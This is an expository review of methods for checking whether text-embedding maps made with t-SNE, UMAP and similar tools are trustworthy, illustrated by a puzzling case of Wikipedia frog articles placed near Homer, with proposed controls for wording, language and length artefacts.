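A pattern can be false even if it appears in every run. When the data were a three-dimensional bell-shaped cloud with no clusters, UMAP drew denser and sparser areas that the underlying distribution does not have. These areas were nearly the same in all 1,000 runs because every run used the same points, with the same sampling noise. An analyst who repeated the layout as a check would have become more confident in a pattern produced by that noise.

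The study also altered the data before each run to expose such patterns, either by adding random noise or by leaving out some points. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened the false patterns with little effect on the usual quality scores. Stronger noise damaged the neighbourhoods but often improved the overall arrangement.

For the frogs and Homer, the most useful result would be a count of how many runs place them side by side. Ten NOMAD maps of Wikipedia would take about 58 hours on eight graphics processors. Repeating the map would expose the moon effect, unless every run started from the same PCA map and so repeated the same arrangement. It would not reveal a text artefact or a quirk of the embedding model, because either would be present in the vectors used for every run.

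### Changing the documents slightly

In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) compare three kinds of change: drawing a new random sample from the documents, duplicating outliers, and adding noise to the vectors. They increase each change step by step, make ten altered datasets at every step, and run t-SNE and UMAP five times on each. They then measure how well each map preserves the structure of its own altered data, instead of comparing the positions of dots. This measurement still works when some documents are missing.

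The tests covered five datasets of 1,440 to 6,188 items. t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity, but small changes to the data could still visibly alter a map. With a little noise, developmental paths in a map of worm cells became less distinct and partly collapsed towards the centre. On the only text dataset, 5,000 newsgroup posts, removing documents lowered t-SNE's scores more sharply than UMAP's. In the PCA map of the worm cells, duplicating just 1% of the cells, mostly outliers, hid all but one of the paths previously visible.

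The newsgroup vectors came from an older topic model rather than a neural embedding model, so they may not represent current maps well. Hasan and colleagues also give no general threshold for too much change, because the threshold depends on what the reader wants to learn from the map.

This analysis would reveal clusters that depend on a few outliers or on which documents were sampled, but not a wrong arrangement that persists through every change. Seven steps, with ten altered datasets per step and five runs per dataset, would produce 350 maps. For Wikipedia, computing them with NOMAD would take about 85 days on eight graphics processors.

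### Angles between groups

Trustworthiness and continuity concern neighbours, so they say little about how whole clusters lie relative to one another. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, measure this with angles. They take one document i from one group and two documents, j and k, from another. Seen from i, the other two form an angle, which is small if their group is compact and far away. The index compares these angles before and after flattening:

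$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(i,j,k)}\big(\cos\theta_X(j,i,k)-\cos\theta_Y(j,i,k)\big)^2$$

Here θ_X is the angle in the original space, θ_Y is the angle on the map, and T is the number of triplets. A score of 0 is perfect. Rotating or rescaling the map does not change the score.

The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of documents, but a sample is enough. Gunaratne and colleagues used 40 triplets per document and found that even ten gave nearly the same score. They tested 19 datasets with up to 60,000 items, including four of text embeddings. Theirs was the only cluster score in the comparison that always ranked a completely random layout last.

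One artificial dataset had five hollow spheres, one inside another. t-SNE and UMAP drew them as separate blobs, which scored well on measures of cluster separation but hid the nesting. Maps that showed concentric rings scored better on the angular index.

The index needs labels for the groups, and poor labels make it meaningless. Large groups dominate the average, but one can also compute the index for a single pair of groups, such as frogs and articles about Homer. It would reveal a badly distorted shape or arrangement, but not an individual misplaced document. It also isn't meant to measure how well a map separates the groups.

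### Which checks work on millions of documents?

| Method | Would catch | Would miss | Largest dataset described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity scores (Liu and colleagues) | dots near a false gap, false small clusters | false neighbours in stable positions, misplaced islands | 25,806 cells |
| Repeated layouts | islands and clusters that change between runs | false patterns that repeat in every run | 2 million points or more |
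| Perturbation analysis (Hasan and colleagues) | patterns that depend on a few documents | errors that survive small changes | 6,188 cells |
| Angular index (Gunaratne and colleagues) | distorted shapes and arrangements of groups | single misplaced documents | 60,000 images |

None of these publications discusses an example with millions of text embeddings. González-Márquez and colleagues, however, applied the simpler comparison of nearest neighbours to 20.7 million abstracts. Repeated layouts and the angular index could probably also be used at that scale, because fast layout programs exist and the index needs only a sample of triplets.

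### High scores for bad maps

A good quality score doesn't guarantee a good map. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, deliberately made meaningless maps that scored well. They trained one neural network to predict each dot's score from its vector and position, and another to place the dots where the predicted scores were high. In many of the maps, the dots collapsed towards a corner. They then spread the dots out with a few rounds of a spring layout, which produced rings, dumbbells and other shapes that looked like findings but had no basis in the data.

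They ran 480 such experiments on six datasets and computed 17 quality scores each time. On the handwritten digits, one fake map had a trustworthiness of 0.91, while the genuine map it started from had 0.76. No single score reliably identified the fakes, and every score could improve when the map got worse. Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score is not enough to accept it. They compared eight scores that measure different things and recommend using the four that fell most sharply on the fakes as a set. Two of these are the share of true neighbours and the correlation between original and map distances. The other two need labels: the share of a dot's neighbours on the map that have the same label as the dot, and the share of dots closer to the centre of their own group than to the centre of any other.

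Some scores detect a fake map better than others. In a set of slides, Telea (2025) compares a t-SNE map of human movement data with a fake version. Trustworthiness fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, because it penalises false neighbours lightly if they come from the right general area. The Jaccard score, which divides the number of neighbours that two lists share by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, fell from 0.37 to 0.13. This means that the share of neighbours preserved fell from roughly 54% to 23%.

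An ordinary layout algorithm has a slim but not negligible chance of producing such fakes by accident, according to Machado and colleagues. But choosing the best of several hundred maps by trustworthiness is a milder form of the same search, and could favour maps that score well because of weaknesses in the measure.

Even an accurate score is usually an average over the whole collection. If a map of 60 million documents preserved the neighbourhoods of 99% of them perfectly and those of the other 1% not at all, it would score 0.99 but misplace 600,000 documents.

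## How can one tell whether the model responded to meaning, wording, language or format?

Even when two documents' original vectors are close, the closeness may be a text artefact, meaning that it comes from the documents' wording, language, length or template rather than their subject.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, write an embedding as a sum of parts, which makes it easier to see where the surface comes in. In a simplified version, a is the part of a document's vector that comes from its subject, and b is the part that comes from its surface. The similarity of documents 1 and 2 is then

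$$(a_1+b_1)\cdot(a_2+b_2)=a_1\cdot a_2+b_1\cdot b_2+a_1\cdot b_2+b_1\cdot a_2$$

Only the first term compares the two subjects. The second is large for two stubs written from the same template, regardless of subject. The last two compare the subject of one document with the surface of the other. The suspected link between Homer and the frogs is an example, because Homer's article is about Greece while the frogs only have Greek-looking names. Real vectors may not split so neatly, but the formula suggests a general test of whether the similarity changes when b changes and a stays the same.

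### Shared names and fragments of words

Shared wording still misleads recent embedding models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested two of them on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. A model passed if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer together than either was to the distractor. Both models almost always passed when the distractor mainly changed a name. They did poorly when it changed only a colour or a size, or who did what to whom.

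Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured how names affect the embeddings of film summaries. They made 20 versions of each summary, changing the names of people and countries but not the plot. If names had no effect, these versions would have a similarity of 1. The averages for the fourteen models tested ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. MiniLM's average was 0.71, compared with about 0.02 for random texts in Parupudi's measurements, so changing the names moved the vectors noticeably but left the versions much closer together than unrelated texts.

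Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend removing names before embedding, which improved results on two practical tasks. Removal works poorly for a species stub, which may contain little besides names. Replacing the name works better because it preserves the sentence's length and structure. For the frogs, the suspected cause is a fragment such as *-phryne*, not a whole word. The replacement should therefore come from another language but have about as many tokens as the original and be about as rare. Otherwise the edit changes the name's length and rarity as well as how Greek it looks.

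In unedited documents, wording and subject often go together. All ten beetle articles that Duderstadt checked in Wikivecs, for example, have titles beginning with *Amara*, their genus. A model that matched only the titles would group these articles as well as one that used the beetles' biology.

Some changes of wording have much less effect. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), Google's EmbeddingGemma gave high similarity scores to matched texts in different dialects of English. This is consistent with the failures that Rizwan and colleagues found, because a model can place a paraphrase close to the original and a misleading near-copy even closer. *Position* (2025), which argues for embeddings that capture implicit meaning, compares leading models with a simple token-based representation. The models did far better than this baseline on surface meaning but only slightly better on implicit meaning.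 If two texts could be close because of either shared words or an unstated theme, shared words are therefore the safer first guess.

### Language

Developers train multilingual models to place a text close to its translations. Fan and colleagues tested how well this works with summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. They counted how often a summary's nearest neighbour in a pool of about 3,800 was its own translation.

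| Model | German–French, before | German–French, after | French–Italian, before | French–Italian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 1% | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| Multilingual E5-base | 18% | 75% | 82% | 98% |
| Multilingual E5-large | 30% | 85% | 83% | 98% |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 60% | 77% | 97% | 98% |

"Before" and "after" refer to a control called linear erasure. It makes the smallest average change to the vectors that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the language better than by always guessing the commonest one. If X is a document's vector and C its language label, the method finds the matrix P that solves

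$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert PX-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

The condition means that every language has the same average vector after a shift back to the original overall average. With multilingual E5, the direction of greatest variation separated the German and French summaries almost perfectly before erasure, but the two groups overlapped afterwards.

Nomic Embed v2 depends less on language than E5, but for four in ten of the German and French summaries, another document was still closer than the translation. Among 60 million articles, far more documents could be closer than the translation, which may help explain why some Russian articles on the Wikivecs map lay far from their English versions.

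Erasure can also remove information about a document's subject. If a tenth of the articles in the Hungarian Wikipedia were about frogs, and almost none in the other editions were, the average Hungarian embedding would partly encode the topic of frogs, and equalising the averages would subtract it. Fitting the eraser only on articles that exist in every language being compared would reduce this problem. Fan and colleagues found no harm on standard benchmarks, but note that an earlier study of multilingual search got mixed results. The method also needs a label for every document, and it did not help when the labels were dozens of news sources with only a few articles each.

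### Length and templates

With some models, the measured similarity between texts rises simply because the texts are longer. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. With an English model from the BGE family, the average similarity between comments was 0.45 at ten words and 0.61 at 150, although the authors and topics were the same. With another model, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.13 and 0.15.

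Such an effect can look like a change in what people write. In an earlier study, Liu had found that right-leaning users of one Reddit forum wrote more alike after late 2022, compared with left-leaning users of another. That study used vectors from DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which preserved its length but not its author, date or topic. The placebo still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The right-leaning users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking.

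Liu and Shu control for length by comparing only comments of similar length. Their placebo would also work on a map, using random articles as long as Homer's and as short as the frog stubs. If these were as similar to each other as the real ones, length alone could explain the closeness.

Subtracting the average vector, a common correction, does not remove the effect of text length. With DeBERTa, the average similarity after subtraction was 0.34 for comments of ten words, 0.03 for forty and 0.32 for 150, so the vectors of very short comments still resembled each other, as did those of long ones. If an embedding model behaves the same way, very short texts could form a cluster just because they are short.

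It can help to match documents by type as well as by length. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that longer texts crowd together most when the added text changes the subject, and least when it repeats what came before. An overview of a family of frogs may therefore behave differently from an equally long article on one species.

Articles generated from templates are short and share wording. A program called Lsjbot wrote millions of short articles for the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray Wikipedias, many of them about species. Stubs like these may differ in little more than names and numbers. If a 40-token stub contains a seven-token name twice, the name makes up 35% of the text. The same name mentioned ten times in a 500-token article makes up 14%.

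In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied related effects in search models. For each test, they made 250 pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles and compared how similar the models scored each document to a question. The models scored a single sentence containing the answer higher than the same sentence followed by more of the article. They also gave higher scores to documents that repeated the name in the question. When a document without the answer had several such advantages, even the best models scored the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. The effect may be weaker when two articles are compared with each other, because a short question gives a model little to match except the name.

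One control for templates is to embed the stub with its name left blank. If the blank version is as close to Homer as the complete one, the name isn't needed to explain the closeness. Another control is to reword the stubs in varied ways without changing the facts. Erasure also works if the documents are labelled by template or source. Fan and colleagues tried it on a mix of newspaper articles and summaries of bills in the US Congress. With Nomic Embed v2, the share of documents belonging to the most common subject in their cluster rose from 32% to 46%.

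### Copies, cut-off articles and missing prefixes

Near-duplicates can fill one another's lists of nearest neighbours and form a tight cluster that reflects copying. The usual control is to keep one document from each group of near-copies, but this can delete stubs that describe different species in almost the same words. A 40-word stub contains 36 overlapping five-word sequences. Replacing a one-word name that appears twice produces a stub about another species and changes up to ten of these sequences. If ten change, the two stubs share 26 of 46 distinct sequences, or 57%, and a program that merges texts with an overlap above 50% would delete one of them. It is therefore safer to compare results with and without the near-copies.

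Truncating articles, as Duderstadt did at 512 tokens for Wikivecs, makes long articles more like stubs. A Wikipedia article usually opens with a definition in a standard form, which makes up a larger share of the truncated text. Truncation may also keep less of the same content in Hungarian than in English, because Hungarian may need more tokens to express it. To check a surprising pair, one can embed a later passage from each article, or split both articles into passages and average the vectors. If the articles are close only when their openings are embedded, the closeness may come from how they begin. Truncation doesn't affect stubs under 512 tokens, so if the pair is a frog stub and the article on Homer, embedding the full articles this way would change only Homer's vector.

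Developers train some embedding models, including Nomic Embed v2, with a short prefix that marks each text as a query or a document, or names the task. Duderstadt added no prefixes for Wikivecs. Leaving them out may move all the vectors by about the same amount, which would hardly affect the order of neighbours. But the omission could matter more for stubs, where the prefix would be a larger share of the text. Embedding a few thousand articles with and without prefixes and comparing their lists of neighbours would measure the effect.

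### Editing a text and embedding it again

One can test a suspected cause directly by changing it in the text, leaving everything else alone, and embedding the text again. Any edit moves the vector somewhat, so the result needs the same kind of correction as the matched pairs of frogs and beetles. If a new name lowers the frog's similarity to Homer by 0.08 and to another poet by 0.02, only 0.06 of the drop is specific to Homer.

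Changing one feature of a text can easily change others too. In Manchanda and Shivaswamy's opening example, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In a second story Jelani does the same, and in a third Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. Thirteen of the fourteen models rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two about feeding a bird. But the Alejandro stories also share the words "the injured bird", while Jelani's bird is "wounded", so the name is only part of the explanation. The film summaries are a cleaner test because only the names changed.

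One can test the effect of language by translating an article. If a Dutch article on frogs is much closer to the Dutch article on Homer than the frog article's English translation is, the shared language may be responsible. However, translation also changes the wording and length. Translating the frog article into English and back into Dutch shows how much of the change in distance comes from translation itself, because the result is in Dutch again.

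### Why two models can share an artefact

If a second embedding model also placed Homer near a frog, the placement would be less likely to be a quirk of one model. It could still be an artefact of the text, because both models receive the same input. If two stubs share a template, for example, any model that responds to wording may place them together. Thirteen models agreed on the Alejandro stories, which shows how widespread a response to wording can be.

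BGE-M3 and Nomic Embed v2 both descend from the pretrained language model XLM-RoBERTa and use its way of splitting text into tokens. They therefore break *Hamptophryne* into the same fragments, and both could have inherited an association between those fragments and Greece.

A second model is more useful if it differs from the first in the suspected cause. TF-IDF, which González-Márquez and colleagues used to check the PubMed map, represents a text only by its words. If the texts are still close under TF-IDF, shared words are enough to produce the closeness. If they aren't, word fragments could still be responsible, because TF-IDF normally treats *Hamptophryne* as a single word. A version that counts sequences of three or four letters would test for shared fragments. Only a trained model could link a Greek-looking name to a text about Greece that shares no such fragments with it, so this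 version would still miss that link.

Duderstadt's slides, *Explainable & Accessible AI*, link to a map that compares Nomic and OpenAI vectors of Wikipedia articles under the heading "Encoder Dependence". For Homer, the useful comparison would be between the original vectors.

### Splitting a vector into named features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to break a vector into features that people can name. Its first half turns the vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Its second half rebuilds the original vector x by adding up directions:

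$$x\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each d_j is the direction of one feature, z_j is how strongly that feature is active in this document, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits how many features can be active at once. A language model then labels each feature by summarising what its most strongly activating texts have in common.

*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) applied this method to the vectors of 8.8 million passages from a search model. It used 32 times as many features as a vector has entries, with about 32 active per passage. The strongest feature of a passage on prices in the 1960s had the label "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". When annotators saw only the labels and strengths of one passage's features, they picked that passage out of ten with 94% accuracy.

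For the frogs, one would look for features that are active in both *Hamptophryne* and Homer. Suppose one is labelled "ancient Greece". Subtracting it from the frog's vector x gives x − z_j d_j, and one can compare this vector's similarity to Homer with that of the original. If the feature's strength z_j is 0.4 in the frog article, and Homer's vector has a component of 0.3 along the feature's direction d_j, the dot product falls by 0.12. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain that the subtraction should start from the original vector because starting from the rebuilt one would mix the feature's effect with rebuilding errors.

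Those errors can be large. With 32 active features, the vectors that Park and colleagues rebuilt missed 19% of the variance, and a standard search score fell from 0.41 to 0.33. With 128, they missed 11%, but the features became harder to interpret. In one test, a language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a given feature. Its accuracy was 86% with 32 active features and 76% with 128. The autoencoder could easily lose the small difference that put the frog ahead of the Iliad.

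The labels are also less reliable than one would expect from the 94%, because the nine wrong passages were random and a rough idea of the subject was often enough to pick the right one. A test with random passages would rarely show whether a feature should be labelled "ancient Greece" or "Greek-looking names". That would require harder examples, such as frog stubs with Greek names and texts about ancient Greece that contain no Greek names. Lamsiyah and colleagues count this kind of test as stronger evidence than a label based on selected examples.

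A missing feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may encode part of what a general one would otherwise encode. For example, a "frog family" feature might carry information about Greek names, leaving the "Greek names" feature at zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe a comparison in which features from models with randomised weights got similar interpretability scores to those from trained models in several settings, so a good average score doesn't show that the model learned the features.

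Autoencoders find features of wording and language. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained them on the token vectors that search models, including an earlier Nomic model, produce before combining them into one vector per text. About a third of the features were purely lexical, such as one for the word "bridge" in any context. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes LangSAE, which removes language features from multilingual E5's document vectors to improve search across languages.

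### Searching the training pairs

If a model learned to connect Homer with frogs, its training pairs may contain the reason. Nomic Embed v2 suits this search because its developers published its training data. One could count the pairs that mention both Homer and frogs and compare that count with the number expected by chance. If 20,000 of the 1.6 billion pairs mentioned Homer and 200,000 mentioned frogs, about 2.5 would mention both by chance. Several hundred would suggest a real association in the data, perhaps from texts about the *Batrachomyomachia*. To test the spelling explanation, one could search for fragments of Greek-derived names and count how many of the texts containing them are about Greece.

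Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced a language model's use of a stock phrase to its training data in a similar way. They looked for features that often occurred together although their labels had little in common. In the data used to train the chatbot model Tulu 3, they found that specially formatted maths prompts occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to respond to this format with the phrase. The same method linked biographical features with features for category lists in a mixed text collection, because Wikipedia articles contain both. Their autoencoder used the internal states of a separate language model, so it can reveal an artefact in a collection but not how a particular embedding model responds to it.

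Finding suitable training pairs does not prove that they caused the closeness. The strongest test would be to retrain the model without them, which is expensive. If there are none, the model could still have learned the association from its earlier pretraining or from many texts that each link only Greek names with Greece.

### A proposed experiment on Homer and the frogs

Duderstadt and colleagues suggested that Greek-derived names may explain the closeness, but short templated stubs, a shared language or a real thematic link could also explain it. The following design would separate these four explanations.

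A test could use 200 frog articles and 200 beetle articles in one language. Each would cover a species from a different genus, with a Greek-derived name, in at least 300 words. Each article would have four versions: the full text and a one-sentence stub, both with the original name and with a replacement. The stubs would all follow one template. Half of the replacements could be Latin and half from other languages, with about as many tokens as the originals. Higher groups would need new names too, because *Hamptophryne*, for example, belongs to the family Microhylidae and the order Anura, whose names are also Greek-derived. A model can embed the resulting 1,600 texts in minutes.

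The explanations make different predictions about each text's relative similarity to articles about Homer, which is its average similarity to several of these articles minus its average similarity to articles of about the same length on other poets. Chaucer and Hafez would be better choices than Virgil, because a Latin name in a text might make it more similar to articles about a Roman poet.

| Explanation | Replace the Greek name | Cut the article to a stub | Use beetles instead of frogs | Translate the species article |
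|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek-looking names at any length | falls in stubs and full articles | little change | little change | little change |
| Stubs in which the name dominates | falls mainly in stubs | rises with a Greek name | little change | little change |
| Shared language | little change | little change | little change | falls if the languages no longer match |
| Real link between Homer and frogs | little change | little change | falls | little change |

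If cutting an article to a stub raises the relative similarity whichever name it contains, the cause is the template or the length. More than one explanation may be right. Suppose the relative similarity is 0.09 for stubs with Greek names and 0.02 for stubs with replacement names, but 0.03 and 0.01 for full articles. Greek names then add 0.07 in stubs and 0.02 in full articles, so most of their effect depends on the text being short. If frog articles were still closer to Homer than beetle articles after both had their names replaced, a thematic link could explain the remaining difference.

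With 200 frog articles, even a small effect of changing the name would be detectable. If the effect varied between articles with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of the average would be about 0.002.

Repeating the measurement with the historian Thucydides in place of Homer would help to separate the effect of Greek spelling from that of the frogs' link to Homer. Greek-looking names should bring a frog closer to both men, but a link through the *Batrachomyomachia* should bring it closer mainly to Homer. Aristophanes would be a poor choice because he wrote a play called *The Frogs*.

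The experiment should also include the Iliad, because the original comparison depended on it as much as on the frog. Cutting the articles on Homer, the Iliad and *Hamptophryne* to the same number of words would show whether the frog still ranks above the Iliad. If the Iliad then ranks higher, differences in length, or something in the later parts of the articles, may have caused the odd result.

The released Wikivecs vectors allow a first test in a second model without embedding anything new. One could compare existing articles on frogs and beetles, with Greek and other names, at different lengths and in different languages. These articles also differ in other ways, so a firm answer would still require the edited texts. Those should be embedded with Nomic Embed v2, using the same settings as Wikivecs (a limit of 512 tokens and no prefix), and then with BGE-M3, the model in which the frogs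 first appeared.

If replacing the names lowers the relative similarity in both models, the tokenizer and pretraining they share may be the reason. A third model with a different tokenizer, such as EmbeddingGemma, would help to test this. If the effect appears only in BGE-M3, the shared tokenizer cannot explain it alone, and the models' separate training is a more likely cause.

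## How do people misread these maps, and are the maps still worth using?

Most readers of a map draw conclusions from the picture alone, without embedding edited stubs or ranking 60 million similarities. Reviews of published work suggest that the picture often can't support those conclusions.

### A review of 136 papers

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers from a field that builds interactive graphics for data analysis. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Two of the researchers recorded what the maps in each paper were meant to reveal, then compared this with what the method preserves according to benchmarks and user studies.

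Jeon and colleagues concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how far apart two points or two clusters are, how cleanly labelled classes separate, or how dense a cluster is. For those tasks, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling.

Researchers looking for neighbours or clusters mostly used a suitable method, but those studying distance or density often didn't. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse of the four methods, while PCA and multidimensional scaling were misused about half the time. t-SNE had the most misuses in total. The pattern was similar in papers published after two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

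About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Some cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves the overall arrangement, which it often doesn't. One argued that t-SNE is stable because its loss is non-convex, but a non-convex loss can have many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

The review judged each paper mainly by its choice of method, because almost none reported their settings. It may be too generous about outliers, since t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary data in tests by Bergam and colleagues. Its advice on distances also helps little with text. On the Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs, PCA preserved distances hardly better than t-SNE, and multidimensional scaling preserved them better but gave an unreadable map.

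### Why the mistakes persist

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would object to anything less familiar. Five said that fellow researchers recommended t-SNE and UMAP, and two said they followed such advice from advisors or senior colleagues without reservation. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

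In a second set of interviews, five of eight experts on layout methods said people keep using t-SNE and UMAP because the software for them is excellent. People who want to try something else struggle to find a working program and go back to what they know. Two experts suspected that people like well-separated clusters, and these methods tend to exaggerate the separation.

The interviews covered twelve people, recruited partly through one university, so they can't show how common any of these reasons is. But they help explain why written warnings have had so little effect, since a researcher who expects no criticism for using UMAP has little reason to read a paper about its limits.

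Jeon and colleagues therefore propose automating part of the work, with software that recommends a method, tunes its settings and warns users about doubtful choices. They also note that people who never make these choices may not learn to recognise a bad map, and may accept one supposedly optimal picture when they would learn more by comparing several. As a compromise, they suggest an assistant that estimates how much the user knows and adjusts its help, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make that estimate.

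Automatic tuning also needs a score to maximise, and Machado and colleagues showed that meaningless maps can get high scores. The software also can't control how people use the map. An analyst may ask for a map that shows clusters, get a good one, and then use it to compare the distances between clusters, which is a different task.

### Familiar patterns as a reason for trust

The same problems occur outside computer science. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 publications that cite the original papers on 78 dimensionality reduction methods, then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in those 71 papers. UMAP was among the three most cited methods only in biology and medicine. Citation counts are only a rough measure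 of how often a method is used, because a paper can cite a method without using it, or use PCA without citing a source for it.

Cashman and colleagues found that researchers often misread these maps, especially when they drew conclusions directly from the picture. In many papers, researchers also used the same map for both confirmation and exploration. They first checked that it showed groups they already knew about, took this as a sign that the data and the method were sound, and then looked for new patterns.

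Known groups are usually easy for a map to get right. Almost any reasonable map of Wikipedia would put articles on video games together, so finding them together is little evidence about whether two small clusters deep inside another region belong side by side.

### Clusters taken from the map

De Bodt and colleagues annotated their UMAP map of the Simple English Wikipedia by running a clustering program on the coordinates of the dots and having a language model name the clusters. They warn that these clusters only describe what is visible on the map and shouldn't be used for further analysis.

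An analyst who ignores this advice may report the clusters as the topics of the corpus. If the layout has split a continuous subject, the analyst will then count it as two topics. The clusters will match the map because both come from the same coordinates, so the match doesn't confirm that the topics are real.

A statistical test can make the error look more convincing. Suppose the layout splits a single bell-shaped group of 1,000 documents in half, and the analyst compares the halves in the original space. Along the direction that separates them, their averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations of the whole group, which is more than 40 standard errors. The analyst would find a highly significant difference between the two halves even though the documents form one group.

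Clustering the original vectors avoids this mistake, but agreement between the clusters and the map may still be weak evidence. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, point out that common programs for analysing cells give the same nearest-neighbour graph to the clustering and layout algorithms. If the graph links two groups by mistake, the clusters and the map can both repeat the error.

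Some analysts compromise by using UMAP to reduce the vectors to between five and ten dimensions and then clustering the reduced vectors. De Bodt and colleagues call the results promising, but say researchers need to understand and validate the approach better.

### Labels written by a language model

Programs such as Nomic Atlas have a language model write a short label for each cluster. The model will usually produce a label whether or not the documents belong together. If 60% of a cluster is about cancer drugs and the rest is a mixture of topics, "Cancer drugs" is a sensible label, but it hides the other 40%. A reader who sees only the labels may then mistake a false neighbour for a document on the topic.

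A simple control is to give the labeling model random groups of documents, matched in size to the real clusters. If it labels those just as confidently, a plausible label is no evidence that a cluster is coherent. Another test is to mix a cluster's documents with documents from nearby clusters and ask someone to pick out the cluster's members using only its label. The other documents should come from nearby clusters because even a vague label would distinguish documents about cancer drugs from documents about medieval history.

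### Choosing the best-looking run

Eight of the 12 researchers interviewed had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasant to look at. Four did so without understanding what the settings do.

Trying several settings is good practice, and de Bodt and colleagues recommend it, but showing only the favourite map can mislead readers. If two unrelated clusters have a 5% chance of landing side by side in any one run, the chance that they do so at least once in 20 independent runs is 64%. A reader who sees only a run where they landed together can't know that they were apart in the others.

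User studies reviewed by de Bodt and colleagues found that people prefer maps with clearly separated classes, so analysts who choose a map by eye will tend to keep the ones that exaggerate gaps. De Bodt and colleagues advise researchers to state which methods and settings they tried and to publish alternative maps as supplements.

### Tools that explain a layout

*Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that goes beyond labels. It finds clusters, outliers and documents that lie between clusters, and prompts GPT-4o to explain each one. GPT-4o receives summaries of the documents and information about what lies near them on the map.

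Ten participants compared the explanations for eight features on a map of 216 newsgroup posts. They ranked CAPE's explanation as the most helpful in 64 of the 80 cases. Explanations that the same model, GPT-4o, wrote without information about the layout came first in the other 16, and lists of keywords never did. CAPE's explanations were better at helping people understand positions on the map, but they were no clearer or more relevant than those written without layout information.

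The study did not measure whether the explanations were right. CAPE explains the layout without checking it against the original vectors, so it can give a convincing reason for a pattern accidentally produced by the projection. In one example, it attributed a post's isolation on the map to its unusual subject, car engines, which contrasted with nearby posts on electronics and encryption. But the newsgroup collection has a group about cars, so the sample may have included similar posts that t-SNE placed elsewhere.

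A useful follow-up would be to move some documents to random positions and ask the system to explain the positions again. If readers found the new explanations as helpful as the originals, we could not use helpfulness to judge the map's accuracy.

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a software package that displays where a layout has changed the original distances. Unlike CAPE, which gives readers reasons to believe part of a map, this package helps them see where they have reason to doubt one.

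### Maps that users can steer

A reader may want a map organised by something the embedding model doesn't emphasise. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, let users put a few documents into groups to show what they have in mind. A language model describes each group, decides which other documents fit, and writes a short text about how each one does. The program embeds this text and blends it with the document's own vector:

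$$E'=(1-\alpha)E_{\text{base}}+\alpha E_{\text{aug}}$$

Here E_base is the document's vector, E_aug is the vector of the added text, and α sets the steering strength. The layout algorithm then makes a new map from the blended vectors.

The system's developers tried this on 120 Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, half positive and half negative. The original map mixed the reviews together. With α = 0.75, a few example groups were enough to organise them by product or, with different examples, by sentiment. Both maps are legitimate views of the same reviews, and the developers say they aren't looking for a single correct arrangement.

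But a steered map is poor evidence about the embedding model. In a simulated test on 112 research papers, the program received five examples from each of four categories. The silhouette score of these categories on the map rose from about 0.11 to 0.24 when the program appended the language model's text to each paper's own text, and to 0.34 when it used only the language model's text. The map with the highest score therefore showed only what the language model had written to fit the user's groups.

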